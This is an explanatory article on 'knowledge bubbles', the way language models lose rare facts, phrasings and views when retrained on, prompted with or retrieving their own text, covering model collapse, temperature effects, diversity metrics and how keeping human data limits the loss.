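# Knowledge bubbles: how language models narrow when trained or prompted on their own text

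## How a model's text returns to it, and how narrowing is measured

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its output often comes back to it. A company may train the next version of a model on web pages that the last version wrote, and a chatbot with a search tool may answer from such a page soon after someone publishes it. If each round of this loop loses a little variety, later answers can contain fewer phrasings, facts and opinions than early ones.

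In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ten times who the best current streamers on the video site Twitch are, giving it the same few web pages to answer from each time. Kai Cenat appeared in all ten answers, xQc in five, and Squeezie in two. They then had a model expand one of the answers into an online article, replaced one of the web pages with that article, and asked again. They repeated this process, and by the fifth round every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc was in all ten, and Ninja, a frequent pick at the start, was in none, although no one had argued against Ninja and there had been no news about streaming.

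"Knowledge bubble" is an informal phrase for this kind of narrowing. Research papers use other terms, which cover different things. Model collapse is the loss of rare material when a model trains on its own output. Druck and Smith use "RAG collapse" for their case, which involves no retraining. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, use "epistemic narrowness" for when a model keeps giving the same few answers though many are valid. Knowledge collapse occurs in society, when people come to know or find less because they rely on models that favour central views.

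### Where the words come from

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three names have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1, these stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A low temperature therefore makes the rare options, known as the tail, even less likely before any loop has started.

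The probabilities depend on the prompt (all the text currently in the model's input) and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of texts. It adjusts the weights to make similar texts more probable, and the change lasts after the training ends. Text in a prompt also shifts the probabilities, but only while it remains in the prompt.

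### Four routes back to the model

Of the four routes, only retraining changes the model's weights. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, ran a compact version of this with eight small open models over five rounds, usually called generations. In each generation, every model wrote continuations of short human-written prompts, the researchers mixed these into a pool of 2,100 texts, and every model then trained on the whole pool. The models started again from their original weights each time, so only text passed from one generation to the next.

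A model's text most commonly returns to it through conversation history. When someone sends a chatbot a third question, the prompt usually includes the first two answers. AI agents that work over many sessions may instead carry a summary, which a model rewrites each time. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces one fact, a user's favourite skincare brand, through such a summary. In session 8 the brand appeared at word 136 of 340. As the summary grew, it moved towards the end, and by session 30 it was at word 1,164 of 1,255. Over the next few sessions every version exceeded the length limit, and the software cut the excess from the end, including the brand. By session 50 the only remaining line on skincare was about a niece who drinks a lot of water.

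Rewriting feeds a draft back to the model with an instruction. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and told it to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. They passed the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, 50 times over. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) treats appending and replacing as separate update rules for a loop. A conversation appends new text, so a point the model stops mentioning is still there further up. A rewriting chain replaces the previous draft, so once a fact is missing, it comes back only if the model happens to supply it again.

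In the Twitch example, the model's text returns to it through retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. If the model wrote some of those documents, the prompt includes its own earlier text.

The last three routes don't change the model's weights, so the narrowing they cause comes from the text the model works from. Removing that text should restore the original variety of answers. Druck and Smith's control is consistent with this, since the answers kept varying as usual when no self-written articles were included. In practice the routes overlap, because an article that a chatbot retrieves this week may become training data for its successor.

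### What narrows, and what the measures miss

Imagine ten answers to the question whether a town should close its high street to cars. Three of them read:

- Close it. Shops do better when people arrive on foot.
- Traffic keeps customers away, so the council ought to ban it.
- A car-free street would be a gift to local traders.

The other seven answers are similar. No two sentences match, yet all ten answers make the same claim, that trade will improve, and take the same side. None mentions disabled visitors, deliveries, or the next street over, which gets the traffic. Kirsten and colleagues found a real case of this in mathematics. They asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes and got Euclid's proof every time, although at least 200 proofs are known.

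Narrowing can be measured separately in an answer's wording, the entities and facts it mentions, the claims it makes, and the stance it takes. Perspective, meaning the range of views expressed, depends on the claims and stances. Most experiments on self-generated text measure wording, or something close to it.

The simplest measure of wording is a count of distinct sentences. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this count to chains of 50 rewrites, where it quickly reveals when a model has begun to repeat itself. The ten high-street answers would get a perfect score. Counts of distinct word sequences have the same weakness, and *PLDiv* (2026) points to human evaluations in which such scores tracked variety of form better than variety of meaning. These counts can also miss a large change in style. In Liu and Han's experiment, the share of distinct four-word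 sequences never fell below 0.94 in the first five generations. Over the same period, when all eight models contributed equally, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words.

For entities and facts, one can compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each name's share of all mentions. It is zero when a single name gets every mention and highest when all names get equal shares. Entropy can miss repetition across answers. If ten answers all give the same list of ten names, each name has an equal share, and the entropy is as high as ten names allow. Druck and Smith avoid this by tracking the percentage of answers that mention each name. Detecting names that never appear requires comparing the answers with an outside list. When Kirsten and colleagues asked for a text about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia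 list, most often Einstein.

Many studies use embeddings to compare meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when they are nearly the same. This method detects paraphrases, which sentence counts miss, but it handles negation poorly. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports a similarity of 0.9 between "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" from a widely used model. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant funding had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with two extra words that didn't change its meaning, and the similarity rose to 0.98 when one of the two sentences was negated.

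*The Vendi Score* (2022) turns such similarities into an effective number of different items. It takes the table of all pairwise similarities, divides it by the number of items, and computes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. Ten identical texts score 1, and ten texts with nothing in common score 10. Errors in the similarity measure carry over into the score. Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and a score of about 1.2, so the two opposite sentences about climate change would count as barely more than one text. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 diversity measures capture the number of groups in a collection, how evenly the items are spread across them, and how far apart the groups lie. The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several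 others on all three.

Measuring the variety of claims takes more work. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic diversity as the variety of claims about the world in a set of outputs. To measure it, the researchers had a language model split answers into single claims, then grouped claims that imply each other. They scored the groups using Hill-Shannon diversity, the exponential of the entropy, which ecologists use for species. Unlike a plain count of groups, this score accounts for how often each claim appears. Four equally common claims score 4, but if one claim takes 70% and three others take 10% each, the score is about 2.6. This is probably the closest existing measure to what people mean by a knowledge bubble. However, it does not check whether claims are true, so a model that makes things up can score high. It also gives two contradictory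 claims the same credit as two compatible ones.

Stance is the coarsest level. Tools such as *TATA* (2023) sort texts into pro, neutral and against. That would expose the high-street answers, but the labels don't record the reasons behind a stance. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that minority opinions fare worse than others in model-written summaries of public comments. One of its examples is a person who welcomes tariffs because they restart conversations about race. If a summary drops that comment and keeps a more usual argument for tariffs, the stance labels don't change. The labels also don't record how certain a text sounds, so "may help" and "helps" both count as pro. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own output, and the text sounded more certain after five rewrites than after one.

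### Chance or pull

A view can vanish from a loop by chance. Squeezie was in 20% of the first answers, so an article based on one of those answers has an 80% chance of leaving Squeezie out, and ten articles based on ten separate answers have about an 11% chance of all leaving Squeezie out. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the general rule that an item with probability p is absent from a batch of M draws with probability (1 − p)<sup>M</sup>. This can happen without any bias against the item, because its expected share in the next round equals its current share. But the actual share varies randomly, and if it reaches zero in a loop that runs only on its own output, the share stays at zero. This is called drift, a term from population genetics, where gene variants disappear from small populations in the same way.

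Directed pull is a steady shift toward something that the model, its decoding settings or a filter favours. For example, the temperature of 0.5 described above cut the 10% option to 2%. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a pull in retraining. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds on a proof about chains of idealised learners, each of whom learns from data that the previous one produced. Such a chain converges to the learners' prior, which is what they assumed before receiving any data, regardless of what data the first learner received.

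Running the loop several times from the same start helps distinguish drift from a directed pull. Under drift the runs end in different places, while under a directed pull they move away from the start and end up together. Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, and different names survived each time, which looks like drift. In Liu and Han's experiment, two runs with different random seeds moved in almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.993, where 1 means identical). Liu and Han call this shared movement "drift", but it is a directed pull in the sense used here. Guo and colleagues varied the start instead. They retrained models for ten generations, starting one series from ordinary text and the other from artificially regular text, and scored how closely similar meanings went with similar sentence structures. The two series ended at 0.31 and 0.33, although the regular text had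 begun at 0.52.

The test can be wrong. A loop can have several places to settle, and luck in the first round or two can decide which one it reaches. The endings then differ even though a pull caused most of the narrowing. This may be happening with the streamers, since Druck and Smith found that models cite their own articles more often than chance would predict, which would speed the rise of whichever names got ahead early. Counting the endings is a stricter check. Under pure drift, a variant that starts with a 20% share should take over in about one run in five, but nine runs are too few to check this.

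### Bubble or echo chamber

Writers on human communities have used "bubble" and "echo chamber" loosely, as *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) points out. The most influential attempt to distinguish the terms is the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. In an epistemic bubble, as Nguyen defines it, other relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics, for example, may hear everything about new opera and nothing about rap. Members of an echo chamber do hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Supplying the missing information can pop a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may only confirm members' belief that outsiders lie.

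For a model, a bubble would mean that a view is missing from its training data or prompt, and that supplying the view brings it back into the answers. An echo chamber would mean that the view is in the prompt but the model discounts it because of its source. The extra citations for self-written articles, which Druck and Smith still found after controlling for article quality, point towards an echo chamber, but favouring one's own text is weaker than distrusting everyone else's. A model's reliance on what it learned in training is not enough to show an echo chamber either, since a model should ignore a document that is wrong. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that this reliance varies widely between models and is far stronger in the GPT-4o family than in the Llama family.

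In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about invented people and places. Most of the models favored governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. Nguyen warns of the same mistake in people, using Wittgenstein's image of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more convinced with each copy. A model that retrieves five articles based on one of its own answers is in a similar position, because all five repeat a single source.

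Retraining blurs Nguyen's distinction between bubbles and echo chambers. In *Breaking ChatGPT to fix Echo Chambers?* (Blog of the APA, 2024), the philosopher John Basl and the student Omri Leshem suggest that bubbles may be short-lived rather than fragile, because consuming poor information can damage the habits people use to judge new information. They do not say that collapsed models are in echo chambers, and Nguyen's definition would hardly fit, since nothing has taught those models to distrust outsiders. But retraining puts the gap in the model's weights, so pasting the missing document into a prompt fills it only for that conversation.

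## Loss of rare material when a model is retrained on its own output

Retraining has the most lasting effect of the four routes. Researchers usually study an extreme version in which each new model learns only from text that the previous one wrote. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, call this a worst case that is unlikely in practice. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), in *The Curse of Recursion*, named the result model collapse. They describe an early phase, in which the model loses information about the tail (the rare material in the original text), and a late phase, in which its output has little in common with the original text and often far less variety.

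### One generation, step by step

Riis runs the loop with a model simple enough to inspect by hand. The starting text is Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, about 4 million words with a vocabulary of 55,000. A program fits the model by counting how often each word follows each pair of words. To generate text, it looks up the last two words, say "Sherlock Holmes", and draws the next word in proportion to the counts, repeating this until the new text is as long as the old one. It then discards the old text, counts the new one and generates again. The loop is the same for a large language model, which has billions of weights in place of the table of counts.

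Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, name three errors that can build up over repeated retraining. The first and main one is finite sampling, because a corpus of limited size can miss things that the model writes only occasionally. The second is limited capacity. A model that can only represent a single bell curve will fit two separate clusters badly, however much data it gets, and will put much of its probability in the gap between them. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next model has to fit only a single bell curve and can do so perfectly. The third is imperfect training, because the learning procedure favours some solutions over others even with unlimited data and capacity. The 2023 version of the paper had only the first two errors. Neither version lists decoding settings such as temperature,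 which can narrow the output even when all three errors are zero.

### How chance removes a view

Finite sampling alone can remove rare material. Suppose each new model reproduces the frequencies in its training corpus exactly and writes M new documents independently. The probability that a view with share p is missing from all M documents is then (1 − p)<sup>M</sup>, as in the Squeezie example. For a view held in 5% of documents, this probability is 0.36 if the new corpus has 20 documents and 0.006 if it has 100. A word that occurs only once in a corpus of M documents has a share of 1/M, so its chance of vanishing in the next generation is about 37% however large the corpus is.

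The view's expected share stays at p, but its actual share after one generation varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/M. Each later generation varies around the share in the one before, so the variance accumulates. A formula in Seddik and colleagues implies that after m generations it is p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/M)<sup>m</sup>]. With 100 documents per generation, the 5% view has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points after one generation and 6.7 after ten. Its average share over many runs of the loop is still 5% after ten generations, but the view has disappeared in many of those runs and grown in a few. The chance that it has disappeared is about 40% by the tenth generation, compared with 0.6% by the first.

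Under full replacement, a lost view can't return, because the next model's training data contains no examples of it and the model gives it a probability of zero. A view that reaches 100% stays there, because there is nothing else left to sample. The view's share changes at random until it reaches one of these limits. Its expected share is the same in every generation, so the average final share over many runs equals the starting share, p. Since each final share is either 0% or 100%, the view must take over in a fraction p of the runs. A view that starts at 5% therefore takes over by chance in one run out of twenty, on average, and disappears in the rest.

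This holds exactly for a table of counts but only approximately for a neural network. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text*, note that the formula a network uses for its output never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A lost phrase could therefore come back, but with a probability of, say, one in a billion, it rarely would.

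Seddik and colleagues prove that with n samples per generation, the average time until only one option remains is at least roughly proportional to n. For the 5% view and its rival, their lower bound is about 20 generations with 100 documents per generation, and about 190,000 generations with a million. No one will retrain a model that many times, so chance is unlikely to eliminate a view that makes up 5% of a huge corpus. However, the relevant n is the number of examples for a particular context, which may be small when there are very many contexts. A web crawl can contain billions of pages but only twenty about whether a certain village should get a bypass.

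Rare words and phrases can disappear much sooner. After 12 generations of full replacement, Riis's program retained 47% of Doyle's vocabulary, 45% of Jane Austen's and 41% of Charles Darwin's. It retained fewer three-word sequences, 21% for Doyle and about 17% for the other two, because a sequence can vanish even when all its words survive. When the program has no counts for a pair of words, it chooses the next word based on the last word alone, which makes its prose more generic. Retraining can also tidy a text. It removed many of the variant spellings that Riis planted in Austen's novels, but it also removed rare correct words.

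Replacing only a quarter of the text in each generation kept 86% of Doyle's vocabulary. Partial replacement slows the loss, but as long as the retained text comes from the current corpus, which has already lost some words, a view is as likely to disappear eventually as it is under full replacement.

### A pull that needs no chance

Sampling at a temperature below 1 can narrow the output even if each corpus is so large that sampling noise disappears and training copies it perfectly.

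A model might give one answer to a question 60% of the time and another the remaining 40%. Sampling whole answers at temperature T raises the odds (the ratio of the two probabilities) to the power 1/T, which multiplies the log-odds by 1/T, or about 1.43 at a temperature of 0.7. The next model learns the new shares as its own probabilities, and sampling from it at the same temperature multiplies the log-odds by 1.43 again.

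| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger view | 60% | 64% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 92% |
| Smaller view | 40% | 36% | 30% | 23% | 16% | 8% |

By the tenth generation, fewer than one answer in a million gives the smaller view. Under drift it would have taken over in 40% of runs, but here it always loses. A larger corpus would protect it from drift but doesn't help here. Even with unlimited documents, the 5% view from the earlier example falls to 1.5% after one generation and 0.25% after two. The shares stay the same only when the two views are exactly tied.

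The example is idealised in two ways. First, it applies temperature to whole answers, whereas real software applies it to each next token, as the definition in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) makes clear. For one-word answers there is no difference, but for longer ones the result can reverse. Suppose that 60% of answers support closing the high street to cars and begin in three different ways, each with a 20% share, while the 40% that oppose it all begin with the same word. A temperature of 0.7 makes that word more likely relative to each of the other three. If the first word determines which side the answer takes, support falls to 53% after one generation, 42% after two and less than 5% after five. The majority view loses because its supporters word it in more ways, so a pull toward predictable wording can change which opinion survives even though nothing in the software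 favours an opinion.

The other idealisation is perfect refitting. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) starts from the point that training a model on exact samples of its own output is neutral in expectation, so any steady sharpening must come from how people run the loop. Its standard set-up departed from the ideal in two ways. It used top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens (here, those outside the top 95% of probability), and it trained on each answer twice. The model kept 79.5% of its entropy per round, but much of the loss was avoidable. Exact sampling raised the figure to 85.6%, and also training on each answer only once raised it to 94.4%. At those three rates, five rounds would leave about 32%, 46% and 75% of the original entropy.

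This is compatible with a proof by Wang and colleagues that all models of this type eventually collapse when they train on their own text. The proof concerns errors that accumulate over many generations, and a process with no preferred direction can still drift far in that time. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that low temperatures and tight limits on the candidate tokens cut rare material out of the next training set. That loss is faster and can happen in a single generation.

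Raising the temperature does not simply undo the loss. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that continuations from the open model OLMo were less varied than the text it had trained on. A temperature of about 1.9 restored the entropy but not the original distribution, because more of the output fell outside the range of the real continuations.

Some of the fast narrowing in experiments may come from reusing the same random draws. A computer's random draws come from a seed, a starting number that makes them repeatable, and researchers often fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results. *Break Step* (2026) shows that when a loop replays the same draws in every generation, it keeps favouring the same tokens. Seven models quickly lost variety in their wording when the draws were replayed, but kept it when the draws were independent.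 Earlier results that used a fixed seed are therefore worth rechecking.

### What the early experiments measured

The best-known experiment on language models, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations.

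The experiment measured quality by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The first model scored 34 on real Wikipedia text, down from 115 before fine-tuning. Later models trained without any of the original data scored 20 to 28 points worse. When every generation included a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. Those models also made ten passes over their training data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

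The text itself degraded more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with Revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow jackrabbits. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Penalizing repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

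This experiment mixes chance with a strong bias toward probable text, although people often cite it as evidence that chance removes rare material. The researchers generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step, returns the most probable one at the end, and makes no random draws. Rare continuations were therefore missing mainly because the search passed over them, which would happen with a corpus of any size. Perplexity also can't show which facts or opinions were lost.

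Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They used OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family, on three tasks: summarising news, completing research abstracts and writing stories. Model 1 trained on human text, and each of models 2 to 6 trained only on the output of the one before. The table below gives the share of distinct three-word sequences for wording, the average distance between diagrams of the sentences' grammar for sentence structure, and the average distance between embeddings for meaning. All scores are percentages, and higher means more varied.

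| Task | What varies | Human text | Model 1 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Wording | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts | Wording | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Wording | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

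Variety in wording fell in every task, while variety in meaning hardly changed. Variety in structure fell sharply for news and stories, but for abstracts it rose until model 3 and then fell back. A common feature can also take over. The original abstracts often linked to code or data, and after a few generations the model was adding one link after another, many with garbled addresses.

Self-training explains only part of the decline. In the story task, wording diversity fell by 26 points between human text and model 1, which had never seen synthetic data, and by less than 6 over the next five generations. Stories used a temperature of 0.7, while news summaries used 0.3 and a top-p setting so strict that the model could usually choose only the most probable token. As with OPT-125m, the results reflect both drift and a directed pull.

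The stable scores for meaning are weaker evidence than they appear, because every output responds to a different article, title or story prompt. The outputs would therefore differ in topic even if the model had far fewer things to say about each one. The average distance between pairs also did poorly when Su and colleagues compared measures of variety. A better way to test perspective would be to ask each generation of the model the same question many times and count the distinct claims in its answers.

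Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, used logic instead of English to avoid the problem of measuring meaning. They trained small models from scratch on 10,000 expressions such as "not (True and False)", all of which evaluate to True. A program can check whether a new expression is valid and what it evaluates to. About 80% of the first model's expressions were true, and by the sixth generation all of them were, so a test of correctness alone would have shown steady improvement. But the number of different expressions in each sample of 10,000 fell to about 400 by generation 15 and fewer than ten by generation 21. From generation 39, the model wrote the same expression every time.

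The temperature was 0.8, which probably raised the share of correct answers by pulling output toward the majority. Applied to whole answers, the formula would take 80% to about 99% over the same five generations, although the real pull worked on single tokens. Briesch and colleagues also ran the loop five times for ten generations from an even mix of true and false expressions. One run moved quickly to all true, one quickly to all false and one slowly towards true, while two stayed even. The direction was evidently due to chance, and the temperature probably increased the lead of whichever side was ahead.

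The most extreme damage occurred in experiments by Wang and colleagues, where models from late generations mostly repeated words common in the original corpus. Even after further training on real data, these models did no better on standard language tasks than models that had started from random weights.

### Facts that fail before fluency

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, looked for a stage before a model writes obvious nonsense, when its answers are still fluent but no longer correct. They call this "knowledge collapse", a term that others use for a loss of knowledge in society.

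The experiment started with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and 8,000 short passages from Wikipedia. In each generation, the model's own continuations made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the training text, and the rest was real text. Training was deliberately light, at half a pass over the data per generation. After each generation, the model answered 100 questions in each of five subjects, including world religions and US history, from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Random guessing would score 25%.

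With 25% synthetic text, accuracy fell only after many generations, and with 50% it fell sooner. In both cases the model kept answering in the right format, often with high confidence. One question asked why the Spanish came to the Americas, based on a passage about Hernán Cortés. The original model gave the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, a probability of 0.999. In the 25% series, the model was still correct in generation 4, but by generation 6 it had switched to "escaping oppression at home", with a probability of 0.936, and its output cited the passage as explicit support. In the 50% series, the model had made the same switch by generation 4.

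With 100% synthetic text, the model still lost facts first, but it soon lost fluency too. Accuracy dropped towards the level of guessing within a few generations, and by generation 8 one continuation just repeated "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms". On a question about religion in ancient India, the model gave a well-formed wrong answer in generation 2, with a probability of 0.813, and was incoherent by generation 4.

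When performance collapsed also depended on how the questions were worded. In US history, with 50% synthetic text, it collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but not until about generation 8 when the prompt asked for a short answer. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be a loss of the ability to follow a certain kind of prompt.

Keisha and colleagues also tried choosing Wikipedia passages about religion for the world religions questions. Accuracy then fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general passages. However, choosing passages this way protects only the chosen subject.

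The direction of these results is more convincing than their exact size. For the US history test, an appendix gives a mean accuracy of 0.72 with short-answer prompts, but the scale of the accuracy plot for the same test stops at 0.35. The researchers also fixed the random seeds for generating text. If they reset them in every generation, the replay problem from *Break Step* could have sped up the decline. They didn't train any series on real text alone, so part of the loss could be ordinary forgetting, which happens when a small model trains on material unrelated to the exam. Still, the decline was faster with more synthetic text, which suggests that the model's own output made things worse. The researchers didn't sort the questions by how often each fact appears in ordinary text, so we don't know whether the rare facts were lost first.

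## What changes when human text stays in the training data

Replacing all the human text with machine-written text makes for clean experiments, but companies don't train models that way. They keep their human text, collect more, and add machine-written text, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because it was on the web pages they downloaded. How well the human text protects rare material depends on how much human text stays and on whether the narrowing comes from chance or from a consistent bias.

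### Replace, accumulate or mix

Suppose again that 5 of 100 documents express a certain view. If each generation's output replaces the corpus, those five documents are gone after one round, and the view remains only if the model happens to express it again.

If the corpus accumulates, the model's 100 new documents are added to the old ones. The next model trains on 200 documents and the one after that on 300, and every later training set still includes the five human documents.

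Under mixing, the corpus stays at 100 documents, but a fixed share of them is newly collected human text. If each generation's corpus has ten new human documents and 90 from the latest model, the view can disappear for a while, but it can return because each new set of ten has a 40% chance of including it.

The table covers two earlier examples. The "chance" columns give the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the share held by the 5% view when the model copies frequencies faithfully. The "temperature" columns give the share of a view that starts at 40% when each corpus is too large for chance to matter and the model writes at a temperature of 0.7.

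| Regime | Chance: after 10 generations | Chance: long run | Temperature: after 10 generations | Temperature: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everything | 6.7 | 21.8 | under 0.0001% | 0% |
| Keep everything and add | 1.6 | 1.7 | 29% | 0%, very slowly |
| 10% fresh human text | 4.6 | 4.9 | 6% | 5.5% |

Accumulation nearly eliminates narrowing caused by chance. It doesn't stop narrowing caused by a directed pull, but slows it so much that the smaller view still has about an eighth of the corpus after a hundred generations. With fresh text, the smaller view shrinks much faster at first and then levels off. If half the corpus were fresh, it would level off at 34%.

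By the tenth generation, human documents make up one eleventh of the accumulated corpus, a slightly smaller share than in the mixed corpus. The accumulated corpus still does better at that point because it also contains text from early models, whose output had not yet narrowed much.

The protection comes from text that has never been through the loop, which is why Riis's partial replacement only delayed the losses.

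### Why accumulation limits the error

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of language models, with sizes from 9 to 125 million parameters. The first model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained from scratch either on the new stories alone (replacement) or on all the stories so far, including the originals (accumulation).

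The researchers measured loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on stories the models had not seen. Under replacement, loss rose with each generation, and by the tenth the smallest model wrote about a girl who finishes eating something and then tastes it. Under accumulation, loss stayed level or fell.

They explained the difference with linear regression, in which a model learns d weights from T noisy examples. The first model's weights are slightly off because of the noise. That model then labels the same inputs with its own predictions, plus new noise of variance σ², and the next model learns from those labels. If each batch of labels replaces the last, every generation adds an error of the same expected size. After n generations the expected squared error is

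σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

If the batches accumulate, batch i makes up only 1/i of the corpus when it arrives, so its noise moves the weights only 1/i as far. Squaring that gives 1/i², and the expected error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After a hundred generations, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation.

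An accumulated corpus is also larger, and its size alone might have explained the benefit. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues had the latest model write an entire corpus of the same size. The language models still got worse, but more slowly. In the regression, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which passes 5 by the hundredth generation and has no upper limit.

Keeping the old text requires generating much less new text than using a purely synthetic corpus, which would have to grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies corpora whose size grows as t<sup>1+s</sup>, where t is the generation and s is any positive number.

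The bound depends on the errors being random, so that they partly cancel. If the models instead share a bias, each shifting its output by the same amount b in the same direction, the shifts don't cancel, and the accumulated corpus moves by b(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows slowly but without limit. This is why the 40% view in the table keeps shrinking. The loss in the accumulation runs didn't rise even at a temperature of 0.3, but a shift this slow could easily go unnoticed in an average over a few generations.

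The experiments are also weaker evidence about human text than people often assume, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original data, TinyStories. The results show the value of keeping original data, whether humans or models wrote it.

In a companion experiment on photographs of faces, accumulating data preserved only some of the variety. After several generations, the models still produced both men and women, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. It would be worrying if models likewise kept the common distinctions between opinions and lost the minor ones.

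### How the same result can count as collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more and more data can stop improving the model.

They also used regression. A share s of the n training examples comes from a synthetic source whose weights differ from the true ones, and c² measures the squared difference. With plenty of data, the fitted weights settle at an average of the two sets, a fraction s of the way from the true weights to the synthetic ones. The squared error of that average is s²c², so the total error is approximately

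σ²d/n + s²c².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If half the data is synthetic, the error can't fall below c²/4. If 1% is synthetic, the floor is c²/10,000, which would matter only once the rest of the error had become tiny. "Collapse" here means that more data eventually stops improving the model, which may still be very good at that point.

Dohmatob and colleagues then trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. Models trained on a larger share of synthetic stories improved more slowly as the amount of data grew. The researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually, but the experiments didn't reach that point.

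Both results can be true because they describe different limits. Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep the amount of data per generation constant and let the number of generations grow, while Dohmatob and colleagues keep the flaw in the synthetic source constant and let the amount of data grow.

In the accumulation experiment, the error after a hundred batches is 1.63 times its starting value. If every batch had been real data, it would have fallen to a hundredth of that starting value. So accumulation prevents the model from getting much worse, but the added data doesn't make it better. One group describes this as avoiding collapse, though the other would still count it as collapse.

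The flaw in the synthetic source can also shrink. Dohmatob and colleagues studied a loop in which each model trained on the mixture writes the synthetic part of the next one, while the real share stays constant. Each round multiplies the inherited part of the flaw by s², so with equal shares of real and synthetic text, three quarters of it disappears. This restored the normal benefit of more data. In their simulations, however, training on the real half alone gave a lower error than five rounds of the loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which covers models that learn from one another, also links collapse to unstable data sources rather than to synthetic data as such.

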